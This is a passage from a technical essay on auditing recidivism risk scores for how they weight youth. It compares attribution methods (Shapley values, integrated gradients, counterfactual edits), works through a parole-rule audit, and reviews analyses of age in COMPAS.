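The Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions: it treats interchangeable items equally, gives nothing to an item that never changes v, and, when two scores are added together, gives each item the sum of its values for the two scores. Kumar and colleagues point out that the third condition has little justification beyond mathematical convenience, so this uniqueness is a weak reason to choose the method. They think Shapley values make good sense for additive models and much less sense for others.

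### Choosing a baseline

The applicant's early arrest contributes 4 points relative to the average person in the invented sample. Relative to the man first arrested at 35, it contributes 9. If the baseline were a group of juvenile lifers whose average age at first arrest was 16, it would contribute −0.5 × (17 − 16), or minus half a point, and the chart would show his age at first arrest as lowering his risk score.

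All three numbers are correct for the same instrument. So a negative Shapley value doesn't show that an instrument gives early arrests little weight, and a value of zero doesn't show that it leaves them out of the score. In the invented sample, someone first arrested at exactly 25 would get a value of zero for that item.

Kumar and colleagues give a simpler example of how the sign of a Shapley value can mislead. Let a score be 2 − (x − 1)², where x is a single input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x for that person is +2. This positive value does not mean that a higher x would raise the score, because 2 is the maximum and any change in x would lower it.

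The best baseline depends on the rationale. If a parole rule concerns how the board treats people who offended as juveniles compared with people who offended as adults, the baseline should be adult offenders with otherwise similar files. An average over all prisoners mixes in many other differences, and an average over juvenile lifers removes the difference between juvenile and adult offenders.

### When inputs are correlated

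The function v(K) requires an expected score for someone whose file is only partly filled in, and there are two ways to calculate it. The interventional version fills each gap with values from the whole sample, regardless of the known items. The conditional version uses only values from people who match on the known items. The two versions give the same result if the items are independent, but youth-linked items rarely are.

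For the first applicant, the interventional values are the −5 for current age and +4 for age at first arrest already given. The conditional values are −8 and +7, if the average of each age is a linear function of the other. The +7 is the average of two cases. If the auditor first learns only that he was first arrested at 17, this adds 4 points directly and another 5 because it suggests that he is now about 30, five years younger than average, for a total of 9. If she already knows that he is 40, she would expect a first arrest at 27, so learning that it was at 17 adds 5 points.

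Conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for an input that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model that outputs its first input, x₁. A second input, x₂, always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is x₁/2 − 1/4, while its interventional value is zero.

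Suppose an instrument gives 10 points for a first arrest before 18 and no other points. Half the sample gets the 10 points, and exactly the same people have a juvenile record. The average score is 5. For someone who scores 10, the interventional method attributes all 5 points above the average to the first arrest. The conditional method splits them evenly between the first arrest and the juvenile record, although the instrument does not use the record. If the auditor added a third input with the same information, the conditional method would give each input about 1.7 points. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results only because one listed a redundant input.

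Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one, because an input's effect on a model is what happens to the output when someone changes that input, however the inputs are related in the outside world. This seems right if the question is whether an instrument uses an item. But an auditor may also want to know whether information about youth reaches the score through other items. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised leaves age out, so the interventional value of age is zero by definition, but the conditional value may well not be, because the employment items can carry information about age. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who value conditional methods for this ability to expose proxies.

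Conditional values require a good estimate of how every combination of items varies together, and when there are many items, there are too many combinations to estimate directly. Interventional values are easier to compute, but they require scoring the same impossible people used in partial dependence plots. A model's owner can exploit such weaknesses by designing the model to produce misleading explanations.

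A third version is designed to use knowledge of how inputs affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) credits an input for its direct effect on the score and for its indirect effect through other inputs. If an arrest at 15 led to detention, and so to later convictions, the arrest would get some credit for the points those convictions add. This could be useful in an audit, but someone would first have to establish how much of the later record the early arrest caused.

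### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of models and methods, an auditor can't reliably infer the direction of an item's effect from its attribution.

The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score in the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values in their interventional form meet both conditions. So do integrated gradients, which are common for neural networks. That method moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the person's values x and averages the slope of the model along the way:

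IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values some distance from the person's own, and that the model could be complicated enough to behave one way near this person and quite differently elsewhere. The second assumption holds for neural networks of moderate size but not for linear models.

Given these assumptions, the same attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the person. An invented example shows why. The table gives the scores of two instruments for a 40-year-old with one violent conviction:

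| Age at first arrest | Instrument S | Another instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 58.0 | 55.0 |
| 17 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 20 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| 35 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

With the man first arrested at 35 as the baseline, a first arrest at 17 gets an attribution of +9 under both instruments. But a slightly later first arrest would have lowered the score under S and raised it under the other instrument. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it depends only on the scores at 17 and 35.

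Bilodeau and colleagues' general result limits how reliably an auditor can tell from an attribution whether the score rises or falls with an item. If her rule for deciding is right at least 80 per cent of the time for every model whose score rises, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 20 per cent of the time for models whose score falls. She could get the same guarantees by ignoring the attribution and guessing "rising" 80 per cent of the time.

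This is a worst-case result, but the paper also has some evidence that attributions often fail on real models. For one family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five standard tables of data, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the example sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

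The paper recommends defining the question exactly, then testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output each time. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, the auditor can calculate how many trials are enough. In the paper's example, the auditor wants to know whether changing ten inputs by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 trials give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting such a change. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so by the same formula a single input needs only five.

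For a risk instrument, the remedy takes even less computation. Age at first arrest is a whole number, so an auditor can score the first applicant at every value from 10 to 40 in 31 trials, without assuming that the score changes smoothly with age. The results show whether his score rises or falls between any two of those ages. A computer can easily repeat this for a few thousand other files, if the agency or vendor allows it.

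Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach an even more pessimistic conclusion. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less complex than the set considered possible beforehand. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees known to be shallow. Finding the nearest case with a different outcome is also uninformative unless the model's output is known to change only gradually. They suggest that developers should disclose such facts about a model, or give explanations that hold for a region around a person.

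These results matter less for the instruments most parole boards use today than for those that might replace them. PATTERN is a sum of published points, so anyone can see how age affects the score without an attribution method. An instrument whose form is secret, such as Louisiana's TIGER, could be equally simple, but outsiders can't assume that it is.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarizes the theorem too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the slope at a point, which isn't a complete method in their sense, can reliably detect whether a small enough change in an input affects the output.

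### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of them cared about which inputs ranked highest and in what order, and 19 cared about whether an input counted for or against the outcome.

The researchers then compared six methods on several models and datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants, and the models learned to predict from seven facts about each defendant whether COMPAS would label them high or low risk. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was similar or weaker for logistic regression. In a separate online study, participants looked at conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on.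 In 86 per cent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the first applicant's age at first arrest, the slope of S is −0.5, the Shapley value is +4 and the edit to 35 changes the score by −9. These values are consistent. The slope is negative because a later arrest would lower his score, and the Shapley value is positive because his arrest was earlier than average. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Two methods based on the slope alone agreed strongly with each other, as did two that multiply the slope by the input's value or its distance from a baseline, but the two groups disagreed.

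Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually badly posed, because each explanation depends on different choices about the baseline and what a missing input means. They want researchers to report those choices with every result. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how each one fills in missing inputs and treats interactions, and notes that correlation alone can cause disagreement even for an input with no interactions. It proposes dividing the data into regions where the methods agree.

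Other recent papers find that explanations can differ even when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) traces the difference to the choice of model. It compared models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the three most important inputs was different, and in 8 per cent all three were. If sex is in the top three for one model and not for the other, an audit will flag only one of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who studies a secret instrument by fitting a substitute to its outputs, as Krishna and colleagues did with COMPAS, because the substitute may reproduce the scores well but use age differently.

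*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that some instability of this kind is unavoidable, because no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. It proposes combining attributions from many models. That could help a developer who is still choosing a model, but it would not explain a prisoner's score, which comes from one particular instrument.

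The way age is represented in a model also affects its attribution. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a 22-year-old whose age was an important input until the researchers grouped ages into bands, which made its SHAP value negligible. Many explanation methods use random samples, so their results vary slightly between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore first measures how much an attribution varies across runs when nothing else has changed. A difference smaller than that is not evidence that the representation had an effect. An auditor of PATTERN should therefore use its actual age bands and repeat any method that involves random sampling.

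A result of zero also needs care, because an input can fail to matter in several senses. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes these senses and recommends judging a method by the one it is meant to detect. For example, age at first arrest explains almost none of the variance among juvenile lifers, but its weight in S is −0.5. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for an input relevant to a prediction and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

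### Matching the method to the question

Most written rationales concern whether a factor raises or lowers the score, so the methods that change an entry and rescore the file are usually the most useful. The other methods are better suited to questions about effect size, accuracy or indirect influence.

| Audit question | Method | What the auditor needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a later first arrest raise or lower the score? | Weight or points | The formula | Not saying which other ages stay fixed |
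| Would this applicant have scored lower if first arrested at 35? | Counterfactual edit | His file and a way to rescore it | Editing the file into one that couldn't exist |
| Is the direction the same at every age and for everyone? | Repeated edits over the whole range, with a curve for each person | Many files and a way to rescore them | Relying on an average that hides opposite effects |
| What is the typical effect when items are correlated? | Accumulated local effects | Many files and a way to rescore them | Too few people in some intervals |
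| Why does this applicant score above or below a given group? | Interventional Shapley values | His file, the group's files and a way to rescore them | Treating the sign as the direction of the item |
| Does information about youth reach the score through other items? | Conditional Shapley values | Data on how the items vary together | Concluding that the instrument uses an item it doesn't contain |
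| How much of the difference between people's scores goes with age? | Share of variance | Scores and items for a sample | Applying the answer to a different population |
| How much does accuracy depend on age at first arrest? | Permutation importance, or refitting without the item | Files, re-arrest records and the instrument or its training data | Treating predictive value as proof of the right direction |

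## Testing a score against a written rationale

An auditor who can measure an item's effect on a score can test that effect against the written reason for using the item. Measuring the effect is often quick, but it usually takes longer to turn a sentence of law or policy into a rule precise enough that anyone can tell whether a score breaks it.

### The procedure

The audit has seven steps:

1. Quote the rationale word for word, with its source and the dates when it was in force.
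2. Rewrite it as a rule about the score that is either true or false for a given file.
3. State which other items stay fixed when the youth-linked item changes.
4. Choose the test that fits the rule.
5. Set a tolerance, the largest violation that will still count as a pass, before seeing any results.
6. Run the test on files that could belong to real people.
7. Report how large the violations are and how many people they affect.

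Quoting the rationale exactly matters because a paraphrase can easily add a direction that the text lacks. New York's 2017 parole regulation, for example, gives no direction to test. The 2025 proposal gives one for the board's decision but not for the score, so an auditor who applies it to a score is making an assumption and should say so.

The texts rarely settle what to hold fixed. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with human subjects on which facts should count when deciding whether two people are similar enough for a risk tool to treat them alike. They concluded that age and sex should count and race should not. This gives some support for comparing early and late starters who are the same age now, but what people find fair may differ from what a particular statute means.

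If the formula is exact and the rule is worded as "must not", the tolerance should be zero. A positive tolerance makes sense when the score involves rounding or random variation, or when the text allows small effects. An auditor who picks the tolerance after the test can pass or fail almost any instrument. The auditor also needs the raw scores, because a score can change considerably and stay in the same decile.

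Whether a higher score hurts anyone depends on its use. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a model for choosing which people with a history of jail to offer mental health care. About three-quarters of the people it ranked as highest risk were under 25 when they were first booked into jail. A rule against penalizing early arrests would not forbid this ranking, because a high score leads to an offer of help. But if a parole board used a similar ranking to refuse release, the rule would apply to most of the people at the top.

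### Kinds of rule

Most rationales about youth fit one of six kinds of rule. In the table, f is the score, z is a youth-linked item such as age at first arrest, and x is all the other items.

| Rule | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | f(x, z) = f(x, z′) for all x, z and z′ | Age at first arrest must make no difference |
| Direction | f(x, a) ≤ f(x, b) for all x and two stated ages a < b | A first arrest at 17 must not score higher than one at 25 |
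| Monotonicity | f(x, z) ≤ f(x, z + δ) for all x, z and δ > 0 | An earlier first arrest must never score higher than a later one |
| Cap on influence | f(x, z) and f(x, z′) differ by at most c for all x, z and z′ | Age at first arrest may move the score by at most c points |
| Forbidden pathway | f(x, m(z)) = f(x, m(z′)), where m(z) is the value another item takes when the youth-linked fact is z | Youth must not reach the score through employment history |
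| Agreement of reasons | Each reported contribution equals the change in f when that item moves to its reference value | The reasons given to an applicant must match what moved his score |

A direction rule compares the scores at two ages, and a monotonicity rule makes that comparison for every pair of ages. Suppose the rules require a lower score for a younger age at first arrest, and an instrument gives a man 55 points if he was first arrested at 14, 56.5 at 17, 58 at 20 and 47.5 at 35. The instrument passes a direction rule that compares 17 with 20, but it fails one that compares 17 with 35, and so it also fails monotonicity.

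Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, propose using monotonicity constraints to build social norms into models. One of their examples is the norm that a juvenile should not get a harsher penalty than an adult for the same crime, all else equal. Flexible models can break such norms by accident. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict bar exam passage from undergraduate grades and admission test scores. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated those with a 2.7 grade average as more likely to pass than those with a 3.5. They suggest that the network had overfitted a region with few students.

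Monotonicity restricts comparisons between people who match on everything else, so it doesn't guarantee anything simple about group averages. Early starters can still have a higher average score if their other items are worse. Wang and Gupta prove that if a score is never negative and no combination of the other items is more than C times as common among early starters as among late starters, the early starters' average is at most C times the late starters'. This limit is very loose when C is 3, since it allows early starters to average three times the late starters' score. Equal averages don't show that a score is monotonic, because they are compatible with violations of any size.

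A cap on the weight given to youth needs a number, and legal texts seldom supply one. In *Flores v. Stanford*, the court thought that the weight COMPAS gives to youth would be "highly relevant to the underlying constitutional claims". In their survey of rules on risk instruments, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an exceedingly high weight might violate the prisoners' rights. An expert could measure the weight, but could not say whether it was excessive until the court or the agency set a value for c.

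A forbidden pathway is the hardest rule to test, because m(z) is a claim about how one fact in a person's life causes another. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a cruder check that needs only scores and records. It compares how well a score predicts re-offending with how well it predicts an outcome that should be irrelevant, in this case whether a person is older or younger than 25. A logistic regression on sex, age, juvenile record, prior offences and type of charge failed the check. This is unsurprising, since age was one of the model's inputs, and it doesn't show that the weight on age is too large. The check would be more informative for an instrument without an age item.

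Whether a stated reason matches the score depends on the reference value each factor is compared with, so a notice that doesn't specify one can't be right or wrong. Suppose the first applicant, who is 40 and was first arrested at 17, is told in a notice that his violent conviction was the main reason for his score. Removing the conviction lowers S by 5. Moving his first arrest to age 25 lowers S by 4, which fits the notice, but moving it to 35 lowers S by 9, which contradicts it.

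A developer's published formula is also a statement of reasons, and an auditor can compare it with real scores. If some inputs are missing, the auditor has to make further assumptions. For example, to check how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues had to assume that for most ages their data included someone whose first arrest was also the latest and who had the lowest possible value on every other scale.

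### A worked audit

Suppose that under a parole rule, invented like the instrument, a first arrest before 25 must not raise an applicant's risk score. The auditor writes this as a direction rule: for every F below 25, the score must be no higher than at F = 25. Because S = 100 − A − 0.5F + 5P is an exact formula, she sets the tolerance at zero.

She starts with the first applicant, whose score is 56.5. Moving his first arrest from age 17 to 25 while keeping his current age at 40 lowers the score by 4. If she instead keeps the 23 years since the arrest fixed, he becomes 48 and the score falls by 12. The score violates the rule either way, but the choice affects the size of the violation she reports. She holds current age fixed because the rule is about the arrest, not the applicant's current age.

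Next she runs the test on six files. All the violent convictions came after age 25, so moving the first arrest to 25 doesn't contradict them. Applicant C is 22, so his first arrest can be moved no later than 22. The board calls a score of 55 or more "high".

| Applicant | Age now | First arrest | Violent convictions | Score | Score after the edit | Points from early arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
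| A | 40 | 17 | 1 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 1 | 47.5 | No edit | 0 |
| C | 22 | 16 | 0 | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| D | 51 | 16 | 1 | 46 | 41.5 | 4.5 |
| E | 30 | 24 | 0 | 58 | 57.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 45 | 15 | 3 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 5 |

The instrument breaks the rule for all five people whose first arrest came before 25, by 0.5 to 5 points. Only applicant A gets a different label as a result. The board needs both counts, because the number of violations alone would make the problem look universal and the number of changed labels alone would make it look rare. It also needs the size of each violation, since a 4.5-point violation that changes no label now could lead to a refusal if the cut-off later changed.

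The smallest fix is to replace F in the formula with the larger of F and 25. Applicant A's score drops from 56.5 to 52.5, and an arrest at 17 now counts the same as one at 25. The formula uses an age that a 22-year-old hasn't reached, which is odd but harmless, because it uses 25 for everyone under that age.

The repaired instrument passes the rule as the auditor wrote it but would fail other versions. If she had held the time since arrest fixed, moving the first applicant's arrest to age 25 would still lower his repaired score by 8 points, entirely because his current age would be eight years higher. He also still scores 5 points more than applicant B, who was first arrested at 35. If the drafters meant that a young first arrest must not count against someone compared with any later first arrest, the instrument still violates the rule and would need a zero or positive weight on F to comply.

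### Equally accurate models

An agency whose risk score fails this test will often reply that the score must penalize youth to be accurate. Testing this claim requires examining other models that predict about as well, since some of them may use youth differently.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, provide a method. They first define a model's reliance on an item, which is permutation importance written as a ratio of the model's average error (its loss):

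reliance = loss with the item scrambled ÷ ordinary loss

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. The researchers then take every model of a given type whose loss is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. They call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance in the set.

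A simple case shows how wide the range can be. Suppose that age at first arrest and a juvenile record, put on suitable scales, carry exactly the same information. Suppose also that the outcome equals that information plus noise of the same variance. A model that gives a weight of w to the first item and 1 − w to the second predicts equally well whatever w is. Its reliance on age at first arrest works out as

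reliance = 1 + 2w²

When w = 0, the model ignores the item and the reliance is 1. The reliance is 3 both when w = 1 and when w = −1, although with w = −1 the item pushes the prediction the other way and the juvenile record has a weight of 2 to compensate. So reliance, like other permutation measures, doesn't show the direction of an item's effect on the prediction.

Fisher and colleagues point out that their bounds extend to other properties of accurate models, such as the range of predictions for one kind of person. An auditor could therefore find the lowest and highest values over the Rashomon set of the difference the rule concerns, f(x, 17) − f(x, 25), for one applicant. If the lowest value is above zero, every accurate model of that type penalizes the early arrest, and the agency has to choose between accuracy and the rule. If the lowest value is zero or less, at least one model within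 ε of the best treats that applicant as the rule requires. The auditor would still need to find a single model that does so for every applicant.

They applied the original method to COMPAS violence scores for 3,373 black and white defendants in Broward County, setting ε at 10 per cent of the loss. Accurate models' reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, combined, ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Their reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. So one can mimic COMPAS fairly well without race and sex, but not without the other three facts. They gave no separate range for age, so age could account for most of the reliance or for much less than prior offences do. The conclusion about COMPAS itself also depends on the assumption that at least one accurate model in the class relies on these facts as heavily as COMPAS does.

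Wide ranges are common when items overlap. Scrambling an item only among people who match on every other item usually gives a narrower range, but exact matches are rare in data with many items. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting each person's value from the other items and swapping only the prediction errors. This assumes the errors have the same spread for everyone, which looks doubtful for age at first arrest, because a sensible prediction can miss by many more years for a 60-year-old than for a 20-year-old, whose first arrest must have come by age 20.

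Recent work on recidivism suggests that agencies can choose among many models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compares RisCanvi, the instrument that prisons in Catalonia use, with two replacements, SLIM and CatBoost. SLIM produces a short list of points to add up, and CatBoost combines many decision trees. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 70 per cent (the average of their accuracy on people who reoffended and on people who didn't) and cut the rate of missed reoffenders by more than 65 per cent, so the complex model had little advantage over the points list. Giving up at most 0.01 in accuracy was enough to find points lists whose error rates differed between groups by no more than 5 per cent on new data. An agency could run the same kind of search for models that comply with a rule about youth.

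*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports an even simpler model, a logistic regression with only two inputs, current age and the number of prior crimes as an adult. Trained on 6,214 Broward County cases and tested on another 1,000, it had an AUC of 0.72, within the range that COMPAS's own guide reports from its validation studies. The model has no permanent youth item and ignores juvenile crimes, but because it uses current age, a young defendant would still score higher than an older one with the same record.

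### Repairs and what they cost

An agency can change the formula by hand, retrain the model under a restriction, drop the item, or report the score with the item set to a reference value. The results are easy to compare when the score is a plain sum like S. The table adds a 20-year-old who was first arrested at 17 and has no violent convictions.

| Version of the instrument | First applicant (40, arrested at 17) | Second applicant (40, arrested at 35) | 20-year-old |
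|---|---|---|---|
| Original S | 56.5 | 47.5 | 71.5 |
| Larger of F and 25 in place of F | 52.5 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| F set to 25 for everyone | 52.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| F dropped and the other weights refitted | 51.5 | 51.5 | 70.5 |

The last row uses the invented sample from the comparison of attribution methods, in which each extra year of current age goes with another 0.4 years of age at first arrest. If S was originally the best linear prediction, refitting without F changes the weight on current age from −1 to −1.2, and the formula becomes 94.5 − 1.2A + 5P. The score of the 40-year-old arrested at 17 falls by 5 points. The 20-year-old's score falls by only one, because most of his penalty has moved to current age, which is still on the form, though he will lose that penalty faster as he ages.

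Retraining under a monotonicity constraint would give the same last row. The data favour a negative weight on F and the constraint forbids one, so the best permitted weight is zero. Constraints do more than this in flexible models, where they can flatten the forbidden stretches of a curve and leave the rest alone. Wang and Gupta measured the cost on three public datasets, none of them about crime:

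| Prediction | Inputs | Constraints | Test result without | Test result with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 2 | 94.89% correct | 94.97% correct |
| Defaulting on credit card debt | 2 | 1 | 81.55% correct | 81.60% correct |
| Defaulting on credit card debt | 24 | 6 | 82.02% correct | 80.86% correct |
| Success of a school funding appeal | 28 | 2 | AUC 0.746 | AUC 0.746 |

Wang and Gupta attribute the one clear drop in test accuracy to random variation in the sample, since accuracy on the training data hardly changed. But the drop amounts to roughly 70 extra mistakes in a test set of about 6,000 people, which seems like a lot to be due to chance.

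A youth rule would probably lower accuracy more than these constraints did. Most of them agreed with the general trend in the data and mainly removed noise. For example, people who are further behind on their bills do tend to default more, and the unconstrained model went wrong at five or six months overdue, where it had very few cases. A rule that an early first arrest must not raise the score goes against a trend that many studies have found. Wang and Gupta accept that constraints can lower measured accuracy when the data are biased. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses similar constraints to correct prostate cancer models that contradict doctors' experience, and examines how the effect of the correction varies with how far the data leave the right model undetermined. Presumably, a constraint lowers accuracy more when the data clearly contradict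 it than when many models fit the data equally well.

Neural networks allow a softer restriction. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ (M × slope)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

M is 1 where a given input should not matter for a given case and 0 elsewhere. The slope is how fast the logarithm of the model's output changes with that input, and the last term keeps the model's weights θ small. Because M can differ between cases, a developer could discourage the use of age at first arrest for juvenile lifers and leave it available for everyone else.

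Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to a corner of pictures of handwritten digits. The patch's shade matched the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 99.6 per cent of the training pictures but only 55 per cent of the test pictures, because it had learned to rely on the patch. Penalizing the use of the patch restored test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the level for pictures without patches.

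Accuracy improved there because the forbidden input was misleading. An early arrest may be a good predictor that a board is legally supposed to disregard, in which case the penalty will probably reduce accuracy. λ₁ must also be chosen carefully. Ross and colleagues advise raising it until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error, and found that a much larger value reduced the model to random guessing. The penalty does not depend on the sign of the slope, so it suits an exclusion rule better than a direction rule. It would have no effect on a score with bands like PATTERN's, where the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

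The same technique can produce candidate rules when nobody has written one yet. Ross and colleagues trained a model, marked the inputs it relied on most, and trained another with a penalty for relying on those inputs, repeating this until accuracy fell or the explanations stopped changing. On several datasets, this produced models that were similarly accurate but relied on quite different inputs. An expert could then choose among them. A parole agency could use this method to look for an accurate model that doesn't rely on the permanent youth items.

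PATTERN is the best-documented case of an agency dropping such an item, but its figures don't isolate the cost. The one per cent loss that the U.S. Department of Justice estimated also covers the removal of voluntary surrender, meaning that the person reported to prison on his own. Voluntary surrender had taken 3 points off men's violence scores and 6 off women's, so it may account for part of the loss. The department also published AUCs from before and after the 2020 revision:

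| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Men, violence | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Women, general | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Women, violence | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The same revision added items for time without infractions, redefined the programme items and dropped offence severity from the violence scores, so these differences reflect several changes. There were also discrepancies in some of the measures used to create PATTERN, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Fitting two versions that are identical except for the age-at-first-arrest item to the same corrected data would give a clean estimate of that item's effect.

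Even with the item for age at first conviction dropped, adolescent offending still affects the score in other ways. In one of the department's worked examples, a 25-year-old man was convicted of aggravated assault at 16. Of his 57 points on entering prison, 6 are for history of violence and come from that assault, which probably also contributes to his 16 points for criminal history. In that version of PATTERN, the points for a serious violent offence fall to 2 after 15 years but never reach zero. Dropping the item would therefore satisfy an exclusion rule about age at first conviction but not a forbidden-pathway rule about conduct before 18.

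Setting an item to a reference value changes only what the agency reports, not the fitted model. In S, setting everyone's age at first arrest to 25 gives both 40-year-old applicants a score of 52.5, which shows the board that they differ in nothing else the instrument measures. Because the developer doesn't refit the weights, the penalty can't shift to current age the way it does when the item is removed. But the second applicant loses the credit for his late first arrest, which raises his score by 5 points. He might reasonably object if the rule was meant only to protect people arrested young.

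The adjusted score of 52.5 is no longer a forecast for the person in front of the board, because he was arrested at 17. An agency could print it beside the ordinary score of 56.5 and explain that the 4-point difference comes from his age at first arrest. This wouldn't reduce accuracy, since the board would still see the forecast. Printing both scores would satisfy a rule about what the board must be told, but a rule that the score must not count early arrests would require the agency to remove the 56.5.

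## What audits of COMPAS found about age

Most of these tests require an instrument's weights or a way to rescore an edited file, and Northpointe gives outsiders neither for COMPAS. Researchers have therefore tried to infer how COMPAS works from scores that a Florida county released, and lawyers for juvenile lifers in New York have gone to court to get the weights.

Nobody seriously disputes that youth raises the score. Stevenson and Slobogin note that the company acknowledges in its guide that age "carries a lot of weight" in the violence score. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested early and has failed under supervision can score medium or high without any arrest for violence. The open questions are how large the effect is, whether it is the same at every age, and how much of it comes from age at first arrest, which doesn't change as a person gets older.

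### How much of the variation goes with age

ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 from the sheriff's office in Broward County through a public records request, and matched them to court and jail records. Stevenson and Slobogin kept the 4,020 cases in which staff scored a defendant before trial and within 30 days of arrest, and added state prison records. The defendants averaged about 35 years old, and 79 per cent were men.

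They had seven kinds of facts about each defendant: age, current charge, juvenile arrests, number of prior arrests, prior imprisonment, race and sex. They ran regressions to see how well different combinations of these facts explained the raw violence score. They gave each year of age its own term, so the regression could fit a curve of any shape rather than assuming that the score falls by the same amount every year. The percentages are adjusted R², the share of the variance explained after a correction for the number of terms.

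| Facts in the regression | Share of variation in the violence score |
|---|---|
| All seven | 72% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| Age alone | 57% |
| Current charge and all criminal history | About 20% |
| Race and sex | 10% |

Removing age from the full regression lowered the explained share by 48 percentage points, while removing any other factor lowered it by 5 points or less. Age mattered less for the general reoffending score, where it explained 27 per cent on its own and added 23 points to what the other factors explained.

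The 57 per cent is a share of the variation in scores across people, not of any one person's score. In the invented sample, current age alone explains a similar share, 56 per cent of the variance in S. A 35-year-old in that sample is of average age, so his current age doesn't move his score above or below the average, while a 20-year-old's adds 15 points. The percentage also doesn't show whether being younger raises or lowers the score.

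Stevenson and Slobogin get the direction from a separate chart, where the average score falls steeply between ages 18 and 30 and more slowly after that. They report that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds on average, but that ratio depends on an arbitrary choice. The raw scores are mostly negative, so Stevenson and Slobogin added 5 to each to make them positive. If two groups averaged −1 and −3, adding 5 would give 4 and 2, and the first group would seem to score twice as high. Adding 10 would give 9 and 7. The difference is 2 points either way, so it is the better number to report.

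Missing inputs are a bigger problem. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledge that age might have explained less if they had known who was employed. They also lacked age at first arrest, one of the two ages in the published formula. In the invented sample, current age adds 56 percentage points to what convictions explain, but only 29 if the analyst also knows age at first arrest. Some of the 48 points in the Broward data may therefore reflect the permanent penalty for being first arrested young.

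Stevenson and Slobogin reply that it matters little in practice whether age raises the score directly or through something like unemployment, because young people score higher either way. That seems right for a judge sentencing an 18-year-old. It's less helpful to a 50-year-old parole applicant, whose current age no longer raises the score and who needs to know what still does.

### Comparison with public instruments

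To check whether COMPAS was unusual, Stevenson and Slobogin then looked up the points in instruments whose developers publish them. The table gives most of their comparisons. The middle column shows the difference between an 18-year-old and a 50-year-old who are otherwise alike.

| Instrument | Points for being 18 | Points for a criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| PCRA, federal supervision | 2 | 2 for three to six prior arrests |
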